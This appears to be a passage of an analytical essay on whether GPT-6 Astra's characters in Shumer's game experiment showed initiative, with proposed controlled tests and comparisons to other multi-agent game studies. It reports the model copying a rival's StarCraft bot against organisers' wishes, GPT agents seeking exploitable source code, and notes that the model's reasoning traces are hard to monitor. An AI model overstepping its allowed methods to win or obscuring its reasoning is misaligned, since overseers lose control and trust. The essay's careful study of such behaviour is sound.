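Shumer himself gave the best argument against crediting the agent with initiative. In the Russian edition of 24 Канал's report, he calls the situation fairly contrived and says that characters with a computer that can run a simulation will "of course" run one. Even in translation, the remark is believable because it makes his own demonstration less impressive.

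His concession explains why a character ran a simulation, but not what the simulation contained. The harness's description of the computer also matters, because a phrase like "a computer for running simulations" would suggest what to do with it. The computer was also new. If a character had been surrounded by the same hut, stream and woodpile for a day, the computer would have been the only line in its input that had changed.

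24 Канал says, without giving a source, that the characters attempted no tasks that hadn't been agreed, but it doesn't explain who had to agree. The characters may have cleared their plans with each other, which would be good teamwork. But if Shumer had to approve their tasks, he must have approved the inner world, either beforehand or when a character asked, and the case for initiative is much weaker.

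### How the same behaviour can arise without a goal

The inner world could have come about without GPT-6 Astra having a standing goal of making worlds, meaning an aim that persists across situations and affects its behaviour even when nothing in its input suggests it. The inner world's existence is therefore not enough to conclude that the character wanted to make a world.

Because a model's choices are partly random, even an unlikely action can turn up eventually. Suppose the probability that a character will try the computer is only one in 1,000 at each decision. In the earlier example, six characters made 720 decisions an hour between them. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one character tries the computer in the first hour is

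1 − 0.999^720 ≈ 0.51

After six hours the probability is about 99%. Real decisions aren't independent, because each one affects the next input, but a very weak tendency can still produce a striking event if it gets enough chances. Viewers will remember that event and forget the thousands of decisions to fetch wood.

Once the character has started a project, its memory can keep the project going. After the harness stores "I started programming a village", that sentence can appear in later inputs, making it sensible to finish the village next. The potato farming in Minecraft may have persisted in much the same way. Deleting one line from the character's notes might end this persistence, even though it looks like determination from outside.

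The model's training text contains many simulated worlds, which can explain why the project was a world rather than, say, a weather forecast. *La hipótesis de la simulación*, a popular book that compares reality to a multiplayer video game, calls *The Matrix* the most recognisable symbol of that idea in popular culture. *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999) is closer to Shumer's experiment, because its characters run a simulated city and discover that their own city is simulated too.

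Programming lessons probably matter as much as the films. A small world with creatures that wander, eat and die is a common exercise for beginners, so the model's training data contains many versions of it. If the input describes a character in a little settlement with a simulation computer, a simulated settlement is close to the most predictable program the model could write.

ARC Prize observed that when GPT-6 Astra met an unfamiliar puzzle environment, it wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. That gave it some practice for building a simple simulation, which is also a set of rules, applied in a loop. The comparison is limited because the rules helped the model solve the puzzles, whereas the inner world had no obvious use.

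None of this rules out a standing goal, but a model with one should pursue it even when that is harder. Before the computer arrived, a character might have asked for one, or laid out a village with pebbles and moved them around. The reports mention only talk of tools and jobs from that period. Because they are short, the lack of any such attempt in them is only weak evidence that the computer prompted the idea.

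Viewers will find it more natural to explain the agent's behaviour by a goal, especially when they see a human-looking body walk over to a desk. Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, argues that language models imitate human language so well that people project onto them intentions they don't have (in *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, responding to talk of artificial general intelligence). His claim is stronger than this case requires. An experiment could test whether the character would have built a world without the suggestion, and it wouldn't need to settle whether a language model can intend anything.

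The model's explanation of its choice would be less reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what its written reasoning shows, according to *OpenAI ha creado una IA capaz de programar, navegar y completar trabajos* (Parolari, 2026). *Astra* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls monitoring such reasoning "fragile".

### The StarCraft tournament

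A few weeks after Shumer's experiment, GPT-6 Astra reportedly copied other people's code in the StarSkirmish tournament, against the clear wishes of the people in charge. StarSkirmish is a continuing tournament in which language models write bots, programs that play the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War* against each other and some human-written bots. According to 凤凰网's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), a Chinese news report, each model gets an hour to write its bot in C++. All the models must play the Protoss, one of the game's three sides. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the two highest-ranked entrants.

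In early October, GPT-6 Astra did badly against Claude and a human-written bot called Pluto. It then downloaded Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had developed in 2020 and one of the best of its time, and used that code as its own entry. In a post that 凤凰网 quotes in Chinese, the organiser, Kai McPheeters, said that he was rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code to remove the contaminated part and would then let the model continue. A few hours later, McPheeters reported that the repaired entry could beat top bots, so the model may not have needed Stardust.

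It is less clear whether Stardust ever played under GPT-6 Astra's name. 凤凰网 reports that the model put the code straight into the competition. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) describes an attempt after a difficult match on 2 October, and *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) also says the model tried. McPheeters's rollback makes sense either way, because the copied code had reached the model's entry in both versions.

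The press called downloading Stardust cheating, but McPheeters's post, as quoted by 凤凰网, doesn't use that word. Giving the model an hour to write a bot certainly implies that it should write the bot itself. But if nobody had told it to leave other people's code alone, it may have treated the download as permitted, as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol tended to do with anything not clearly forbidden. Slashdot's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft* (2026), attributes frustration to the model. A simpler explanation is that the model's input contained an instruction to win and a list of defeats, and using Stardust was a good way to stop losing.

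The StarCraft tournament gave the model its goal, but nobody offered it the method it used, which was to look beyond the material it had been given, find a stronger bot and copy it. Shumer's character programmed a village using something already on a desk, with a description that suggested what to do with it. The StarCraft case is therefore better evidence that GPT-6 Astra can depart from what people expect.

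The equivalent in the outer world would have been a character using the computer to raise its own warmth. That would have served the goal Shumer gave the characters, but in a way he hadn't planned.

Shumer has the impression that GPT-6 Astra is more reserved than its predecessor about doing things it wasn't asked to do. He may well be right about its usual behavior, but the tournament shows that the model still does such things sometimes, though one case can't establish how often.

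### A test that would settle it

Shumer's experiment can't show how much the character acted on its own initiative and how much it was prompted by having a computer meant for simulations, because every character with a computer had that kind. A proper test would change one thing at a time. Whoever ran it would publish the prompts, the code and a complete log, so that anyone could check what each character knew.

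The first change would be to the computer's description. In half the runs, the harness would describe it as "a computer for running simulations". In the other half, the description would be "There is a computer. You can write programs and run them on it," and the prompts would not mention simulation at all. A sensible character might then use the computer to keep track of the food store. If inner worlds appeared only in the runs that mentioned simulations, the wording would have produced them.

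The second change would be to place the computer alone in some runs and, in others, alongside five other working objects, such as a loom, a telescope, a kiln, a fishing boat and a drum. If the characters picked among the six objects at random, they would choose the computer first in about 17% of those runs. The objects should swap places between runs, because a character may use whatever is closest or comes first in its list.

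A few runs should have no computer. If a character still asked for one, or started building a village out of pebbles, that would be the most direct evidence of a standing goal. The test should also include models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which Shumer was already comparing with GPT-6 Astra. If several models built worlds equally often, the likeliest causes would be the prompts and the kinds of text that all the models learn from. If only GPT-6 Astra did so, the cause would more likely be something specific to that model.

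The researchers would have to define success before they started. They might require a program that runs without errors and tracks several residents over time, which would exclude a spreadsheet that only counts berries. The person judging the programs shouldn't know which description the character received. All runs should be the same length, and all should count, including uneventful ones and those in which everyone freezes on the first night.

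#### What two successes can show

Shumer reportedly repeated the experiment for filming, so the public evidence may consist of two successes. Suppose that these were the only two runs and that they were independent. If the true success rate is p, the chance that both succeed is p × p. This equals 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.22

Two successes therefore rule out only success rates below about 22% at the 95% level, so the same set-up could fail nearly four times in five and still have produced everything Shumer showed.

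With n successes in n runs, the lowest rate that still fits is 0.05^(1/n):

| Runs, all successful | Lowest rate that fits at the 95% level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The evidence would be even weaker if there were unreported runs. If the true success rate were 10%, twenty runs would have a 61% chance of producing at least two successes. There is no sign that Shumer discarded any runs.

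Even 59 successes out of 59 would only confirm his remark that characters with a simulation computer will run a simulation. To learn about initiative, the researchers need to compare the results under the two descriptions. Suppose that characters built worlds in 36 of 40 runs when the harness mentioned simulation and in 12 of 40 when it didn't. The difference would be 60 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. The wording would then account for most of the behaviour, but the 30% rate without any hint would also be a finding about the model.

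Two descriptions, each with the computer alone or among other objects, make four combinations. Forty runs of each would make 160 runs per model. If a run lasted two hours and cost $36 an hour, as in the earlier example with six characters, testing each model would cost $11,520 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Leaving out Unreal's graphics and sending only text to one character per run would reduce that to $1,920, at $6 an hour, but it couldn't show how a group affects the decision.

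Shumer could also run a much cheaper test himself if he kept his logs. He could take the exact input that the model received just before the character went to the computer and send it to the model 500 times, then remove any mention of simulation and send it another 500 times. At five cents a call, all 1,000 calls would cost $50, or about $100 if the model reasoned at greater length. The test would cover only one moment in one run, but it would show how much the character's choice of the computer depended on the mention of simulation.

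The inner worlds would need a separate comparison. If forty characters all programmed a village with a berry shortage, the village would look like the model's default, however freely each character seemed to choose. The researchers could also vary the characters' descriptions. If a fisherman programmed a sea and a cook programmed a market, that would suggest the contents come largely from whoever wrote the descriptions. In Shumer's world, that could have been Shumer or GPT-6 Astra.

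## What better documented societies of AI characters show

Nobody appears to have run these tests on Shumer's characters, but other groups have put language models into shared game worlds and published their methods, some with logs. Their results show how common it is for AI characters to discuss tools and divide up work, and what such characters do when they can write programs.

### Fifty agents and a food ledger

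The closest comparison is Civ50, which the start-up investor Y Combinator ran with Olam Labs, a company that builds multi-agent environments for AI labs. *50体のAIに『マインクラフト』で文明づくりさせたらどうなるか。“ビビリお役所仕事集団”が誕生した* (Morooka, 2026) dates its publication to 30 October, eight weeks after Shumer's footage reached the gaming press. According to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents driven by GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, spent three hours in a Minecraft survival world with one goal, "Build a thriving civilization."

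The agents could send each other private messages and look up names in a directory. They also shared a sandbox computer where they could save files and run scripts. The harness used Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters with code, and anyone can download it.

The agents started by gathering wood, which a Minecraft player needs to make the first tools. Within 90 seconds they had harvested almost every tree within reach of the starting point. Cutting down the nearest tree is a sensible first move for one player, but all fifty agents did it at once because they ran the same model in nearly the same surroundings.

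An agent named Ada became the leader because it was listed first in the directory. (It is unrelated to the invented Ada by the campfire.) Others messaged it for approval, and it wrote a plan for the colony in the shared sandbox. In the plan, Ada asked agents to save saplings and look further away for wood, and it assigned jobs: Tamsin would coordinate the food, Hugo and Rafe would hunt at dawn, and Zane would plant crops by the river. Shumer reported much the same behaviour. Here it followed from a goal that doesn't mention jobs or cooperation, although "civilization" implies both.

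The directory is part of the harness, so who was in charge seems to have depended on an incidental detail of the software. Shuffling the names and running the world again would test this. If Shumer's harness also lists the characters in a fixed order, viewers could mistake the effect of that order for a strong personality.

The first night went badly. Of the 34 deaths in the 180-minute run, 22 came in the first 20 minutes. An agent that died soon reappeared, having lost only the items it was carrying. Even so, the agents dropped many of their ambitious projects and spent the following nights huddled in shelters.

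Y Combinator attributes this to growing caution, which would resemble GPT-6 Astra's retreat into potato farming. Ada's memo on food gives another reason. In it, Ada named a hungry workforce as the constraint and told the others to stop optional digging and distant scouting and to "idle in lit closed shelters" between short tasks. Mining and running use up food in Minecraft, so staying indoors saved food as well as protecting them from monsters.

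In the standard game, a player who dies reappears with a full food bar. If that rule applied here, a starving agent could have left its belongings in a chest, let a zombie kill it and come back fed. The agents set up a rationing office instead. An agent called Ines kept the ledger. About an hour into the run, Ines approved one cooked cod for Lorcan, whose food level was 3 out of 20, with instructions to eat it and confirm the result. In a memo, Ada required proof that the recipient had eaten before anyone marked a meal as served, warning that the tools' record of who picked up an item wasn't enough.

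The colony also had written rules, permits and appointed operators. 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026) reports that four agents spent 11 minutes, more than half of a 20-minute Minecraft day, deciding who should be the only one allowed to fertilise a single wheat field.

The agents sent about 5,900 messages in total, or one per agent every minute and a half, but they were still short of food. A viewer who overheard just one exchange, about hoes or who should hunt, could easily have thought the group was cooperating well.

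The deaths, messages, tool calls and food levels are measurements, and some of the data and the agents' files can be downloaded. The bureaucracy is also well documented, because the agents wrote it down. The claim that fear of dying changed the agents' behaviour is an interpretation, and testing it would require a second colony without the death log that the agents kept on their computer. Y Combinator later started a colony of 25 agents on GPT-6.1 Terra, but it differs from the first in both the model and the number of agents.

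Civ50 is also relevant to the inner world, because its agents had a working computer for the whole three hours. The files Y Combinator presents are plans, food records and a list of deaths, and there is no report of a simulated village. These agents urgently needed to keep records, and nobody had told them the computer was for running simulations.

### Two ways of running a team

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also set GPT agents against Claude agents in Mindustry, a game that combines real-time strategy with tower defence. Each side had 50 agents, and GPT won six of the seven matches, according to 凤凰网. The GPT agents worked like a swarm, splitting jobs into small pieces and messaging constantly. The Claude agents acted more as if a single leader directed them, although they reached agreement fairly democratically. The researchers concluded that a swarm wins more reliably when a game demands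 quick reactions.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two teams were evenly matched, the chance that GPT would win at least six of seven matches is

(7 + 1)/2^7 ≈ 0.06

Each side had its own model and its own style of coordination, so the matches also can't separate the effects of the two. Testing whether the swarm helped would require matches between GPT agents in a swarm and GPT agents under one leader.

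In Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team protects its bed and attacks the others', ten agents played on each side. At one point, a faulty tool prevented the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a short summary of a ZDNet article, adds that GPT agents looked for source code that would give them an advantage and that Claude agents didn't exploit the games this way. That would fit GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in the StarCraft tournament, but a summary of a news article is weak evidence.

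ClawBeat names GPT-6.1 Sol as the GPT model in both Civ50 and these Mindustry matches. Its agents formed a hierarchy with permits in Civ50's survival world but a fast, loose swarm in Mindustry, so the game and the harness must have shaped the group as much as the model did. The model's name is therefore a risky basis for predicting how Shumer's characters organised themselves.

### Four agents and a dragon

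A Google DeepMind experiment gives a better example of agents dividing up work. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four agents in a new survival world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents used Mineflayer, the in-game chat and a shared memory. Nobody assigned them roles or wrote programs for them.

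The four agents had stone tools after six minutes and iron ones after fourteen. One agent concentrated on supplies, another on a portal to the next region, and a third on tools and on finding the fortress and stronghold. The fourth built shelters for fighting endermen and later killed the dragon. The agents also recovered each other's belongings after deaths. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, and the agents wrote 2,783 programs during it.

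Their record looks very different from that of Civ50:

| | Civ50 | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 4 |
| Length of run | 3 hours | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Messages | about 5,900 | 229 |
| Messages per agent per hour | 39 | 2 |
| Deaths | 34 | 605 |
| Deaths per agent per hour | 0.2 | 5.6 |

Each Gemini agent died about once every 11 minutes and carried on, so AI agents don't inevitably become timid after a few deaths. The Gemini agents also sent far fewer messages, though the shared memory may have replaced some of them. The models, goals and group sizes all differ, and fighting a dragon is bound to be deadlier than farming, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the differences.

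The goal is a good candidate. Killing a dragon has clear steps and a definite end, while nobody can say at what point a civilisation is thriving. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a different setting. It compared agents that shared a directory of files with the same number working alone, and none of them had assigned roles. On unfamiliar puzzles, a team did as well as about four times as many independent agents. On a problem of packing shapes together, four communicating agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four working alone.

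However, the independent agents could do better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. Survival gives some feedback, because a character can check its warmth, but it doesn't show which of two villages is better. If Shumer asked his characters only to cooperate and stay alive, talking might have helped them through the first winter but achieved little after that.

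### The thousand agents of Project Sid

AI characters were specialising in jobs well before GPT-6 Astra. In 2024 the start-up Altera put groups of 10 to more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft, and *Project Sid* describes the agents and their societies. The larger simulations had 500 to 1,000 agents in several communities, while more detailed tests used up to 50 agents. The underlying model was GPT-4o.

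The design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), addresses two problems. One is that a character can't react to a zombie while it waits for a slow model to plan. PIANO therefore runs ten modules at once and at different speeds, for jobs such as memory, speech and movement. They all read from and write to a shared record of the character's state. Fast reflexes use small neural networks instead of a language model.

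The second problem is that running modules in parallel can make a character say one thing and do another. In the paper's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module produces the reply "Sure thing!", while the module that chooses actions sends Abby exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe that doesn't exist.

PIANO therefore has one module, the Cognitive Controller, make the main decisions. It receives only some of the character's information, and the designers can adjust which information that is. It then sends its decision to the other modules. If the controller decides to hand over the pickaxe, the speech module gets that decision before answering Bob.

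If Shumer's harness used separate calls for talking and acting, the characters he overheard could have discussed tools without making any. A tool in a character's bag would be better evidence of toolmaking than talk about tools, but 24 Канал reports only the talk.

#### What Altera measured

Altera first tested 25 agents that were too far apart to interact. In half an hour, each collected an average of 17 different kinds of item. Individual totals ranged from fewer than 5 to 40, mostly because of where the agents started. Agents collected fewer kinds without the module that compares an action's expected result with its actual result. In a longer test, 49 agents together collected about 320 kinds of item in four hours, roughly a third of those in the game.

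In one social test, the researchers put a chef with limited food among four hungry characters who felt differently about the chef. Over six repeats, the chef gave more food to the characters it judged to value it most. In societies of 50, characters accurately judged how likeable the others were, and without the social modules their relationships stayed closer to neutral. In some of these tests, a language model scored the characters' feelings by reading summaries they generated, so the scores depend partly on how a model describes itself.

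Agents in one village settled into jobs such as farming and guarding, although they all had the same overall goal. This is good evidence that jobs can emerge without being listed in the prompt. However, the designers had given the agents a social awareness module to keep track of other characters, and the jobs didn't emerge properly without it. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra needs such a module or can do the same from a plain record of events.

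The tax vote involved much more preparation. The designers wrote a tax law and a procedure for changing it, then added characters instructed to campaign for or against taxation. The other agents' votes tended to follow the campaign they had heard. This shows that AI characters can influence each other and act on a rule they have changed, but they didn't invent taxes or elections.

#### What the designers had to prop up

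OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* says the agents needed "just a nudge" in their prompts and no further input from their creators. But BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that groups of agents fell into endless loops of polite agreement or kept chasing goals they couldn't reach. Robert Yang, who led the project, said the team had to add mechanisms to stop the society from collapsing. *What is Project Sid?* also says additions to the design reduced endless loops of actions.

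The two accounts are compatible if the team made the changes between runs and then left the agents alone. Shumer could have done the same, and "on its own" would then truthfully describe the final run, even after many earlier repairs.

Some of the best-known stories from the project are anecdotes. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* quotes a video in which the most active trader was the priest, and BBC Science Focus describes agents bribing their peers for influence. A researcher could use a log to count the emeralds a priest gave away, but would need evidence from the priest's messages or decisions to call those gifts bribes. Even then, the model may have been playing a familiar kind of character.

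None of these accounts mentions an agent building another populated world. Project Sid's agents could act in Minecraft but had no general-purpose computer, so the project provides little evidence about what they would have done with one.

### Fifteen days in five worlds

Emergence World tested what happens when only the model changes. The company Emergence AI ran five worlds of ten agents each in parallel for 15 days of real time. Four of the worlds used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of models (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, *Emergence World*, 2026).

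Each world had more than 40 places, including a library and a town hall, and more than 120 tools. Many tools worked only in certain places. For example, the software rejected an agent's vote unless the agent was at the town hall. Agents could change the rules if 70% of the eligible voters present agreed. Agents that failed to maintain their resources gradually lost the ability to act.

The Claude world had no crimes, and almost every proposal passed, according to heise online's *Research simulation*. The Gemini world had 683 crimes in the 15 days. The Grok world had 180 crimes, and its population died out within four days, according to Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026).

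Despite their much lower total, the Grok agents committed crimes at nearly the same rate as the Gemini agents until no Grok agents were left. Their 180 crimes in four days come to 45 a day, and Gemini's 683 in fifteen days come to about 46. The designers made such behaviour possible by giving the agents tools such as `punch` and `intimidate` alongside `hug`. The nearly unanimous votes could reflect the same excessive agreeableness as in Smallville rather than good government.

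Emergence AI kept the roles and starting conditions the same in every world, which makes this a much better comparison than Bed Wars or Mindustry. However, the agents had access to live news, weather and the internet, so their surroundings weren't completely controlled. The bigger weakness is that each model had only one world, so the Grok world's failure to survive for two weeks could have been bad luck.

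Perhaps the most useful finding for Shumer's experiment comes from the mixed world, where agents behaved differently than agents with the same model did in a world of their own. An agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on its neighbours. All of Shumer's characters presumably ran on GPT-6 Astra, so they and their neighbours would have shared the same tendencies, such as a tendency to hold meetings.

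The designers gave the agents roles such as engineer, explorer and resource strategist. The roles influenced how each agent described its function but didn't restrict what it could do. Civ50 and the four Gemini agents are better evidence on whether a division of labour emerges by itself.

#### Python for everyone

Emergence World's agents could run Python code anywhere and at any time. They could also write new tools, which became available to everyone if the other agents approved them, and they could vote to create new agents. Creating an agent is closer to what Shumer's character did than anything in Civ50, though it adds to the existing world and doesn't create a second one.

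Each world had ten agents and ran for 15 days, so there were up to 3,600 agent-hours in which an agent could have programmed a simulated village. Neither the main findings of Akkil and colleagues nor the press reports mention one. A small simulation could easily be in the logs without having been reported, and since the company has released its log data and prompts, someone could search the code for it.

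### Changes of model, prompt and seed

A behaviour is robust if it survives changes that shouldn't matter much, such as a different random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). Sharing out work looks fairly robust across models. GPT-4o did it in 2024 with PIANO's modules, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon did it in 2026 with more general harnesses. Park, Kontonis and colleagues also found that communication helped with more than one company's models. They used Claude for the puzzles and packing, and GPT-5.6 Sol to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits.

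Groups vary much more in how they use their division of labour. One colony spent its time on permits, one team killed a dragon, and Emergence AI's worlds ranged from a lawful society to extinction. If Shumer repeated the run for filming, as reported, the second run could therefore have produced the same talk about tools but a completely different village.

Random variation is harder to assess because long runs are expensive and researchers seldom repeat them. Altera averaged its item test over five simulations and repeated its small social tests four to six times. In the video that Slashdot quotes, the team says the worlds it runs every day are "always different". That claim is believable, but it doesn't show which differences are large.

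The biggest gap in these experiments is that none tested the prompt by changing only a sentence about cooperation and counting how often the agents then divided up the work. Civ50 had one goal and one run. Emergence AI changed the model and kept the instructions fixed, while Altera's most informative comparisons removed parts of the software. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the conversation in the outer world came from Shumer's request for a group that had to cooperate.

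### What to expect of the Unreal Engine characters

Shumer's report that his characters discussed tools and jobs is very likely true, because agents with comparable models did so within minutes in Minecraft when given only a general goal.

The characters' conversation is poor evidence of how well they cooperated, though. Civ50's agents, for example, discussed food for three hours but stayed hungry. Better evidence about the outer world would be how many tools the characters made, whether the food store grew and how many of them survived.

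The inner world is the unusual part:

| Experiment | Could the agents run code? | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Civ50 | Yes, on a shared computer | Plans, ledgers and a death log |
| Gemini team | Yes, through Mineflayer | Controlling their players |
| Project Sid | No, game actions only | None |
| Emergence World | Yes, in Python | No populated world reported |
| Shumer's outer world | Yes, on the computer he added | A populated inner world |

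Three of the other four experiments gave agents a way to run code, but there are no reports of those agents building an inner world. This makes it doubtful that a language model will usually build one as soon as it can program. However, the Gemini agents were trying to kill a dragon, and Civ50's agents had no surplus food. A well-fed character with nothing urgent to do might behave differently, and GPT-6 Astra may be more inclined to build worlds than the other models.

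The simplest explanation for the difference is that only Shumer is known to have offered his characters a computer specifically for running simulations. If he had given them an ordinary computer and a poor harvest, one of them might well have acted like Ines, who checked whether Lorcan had eaten his fish.
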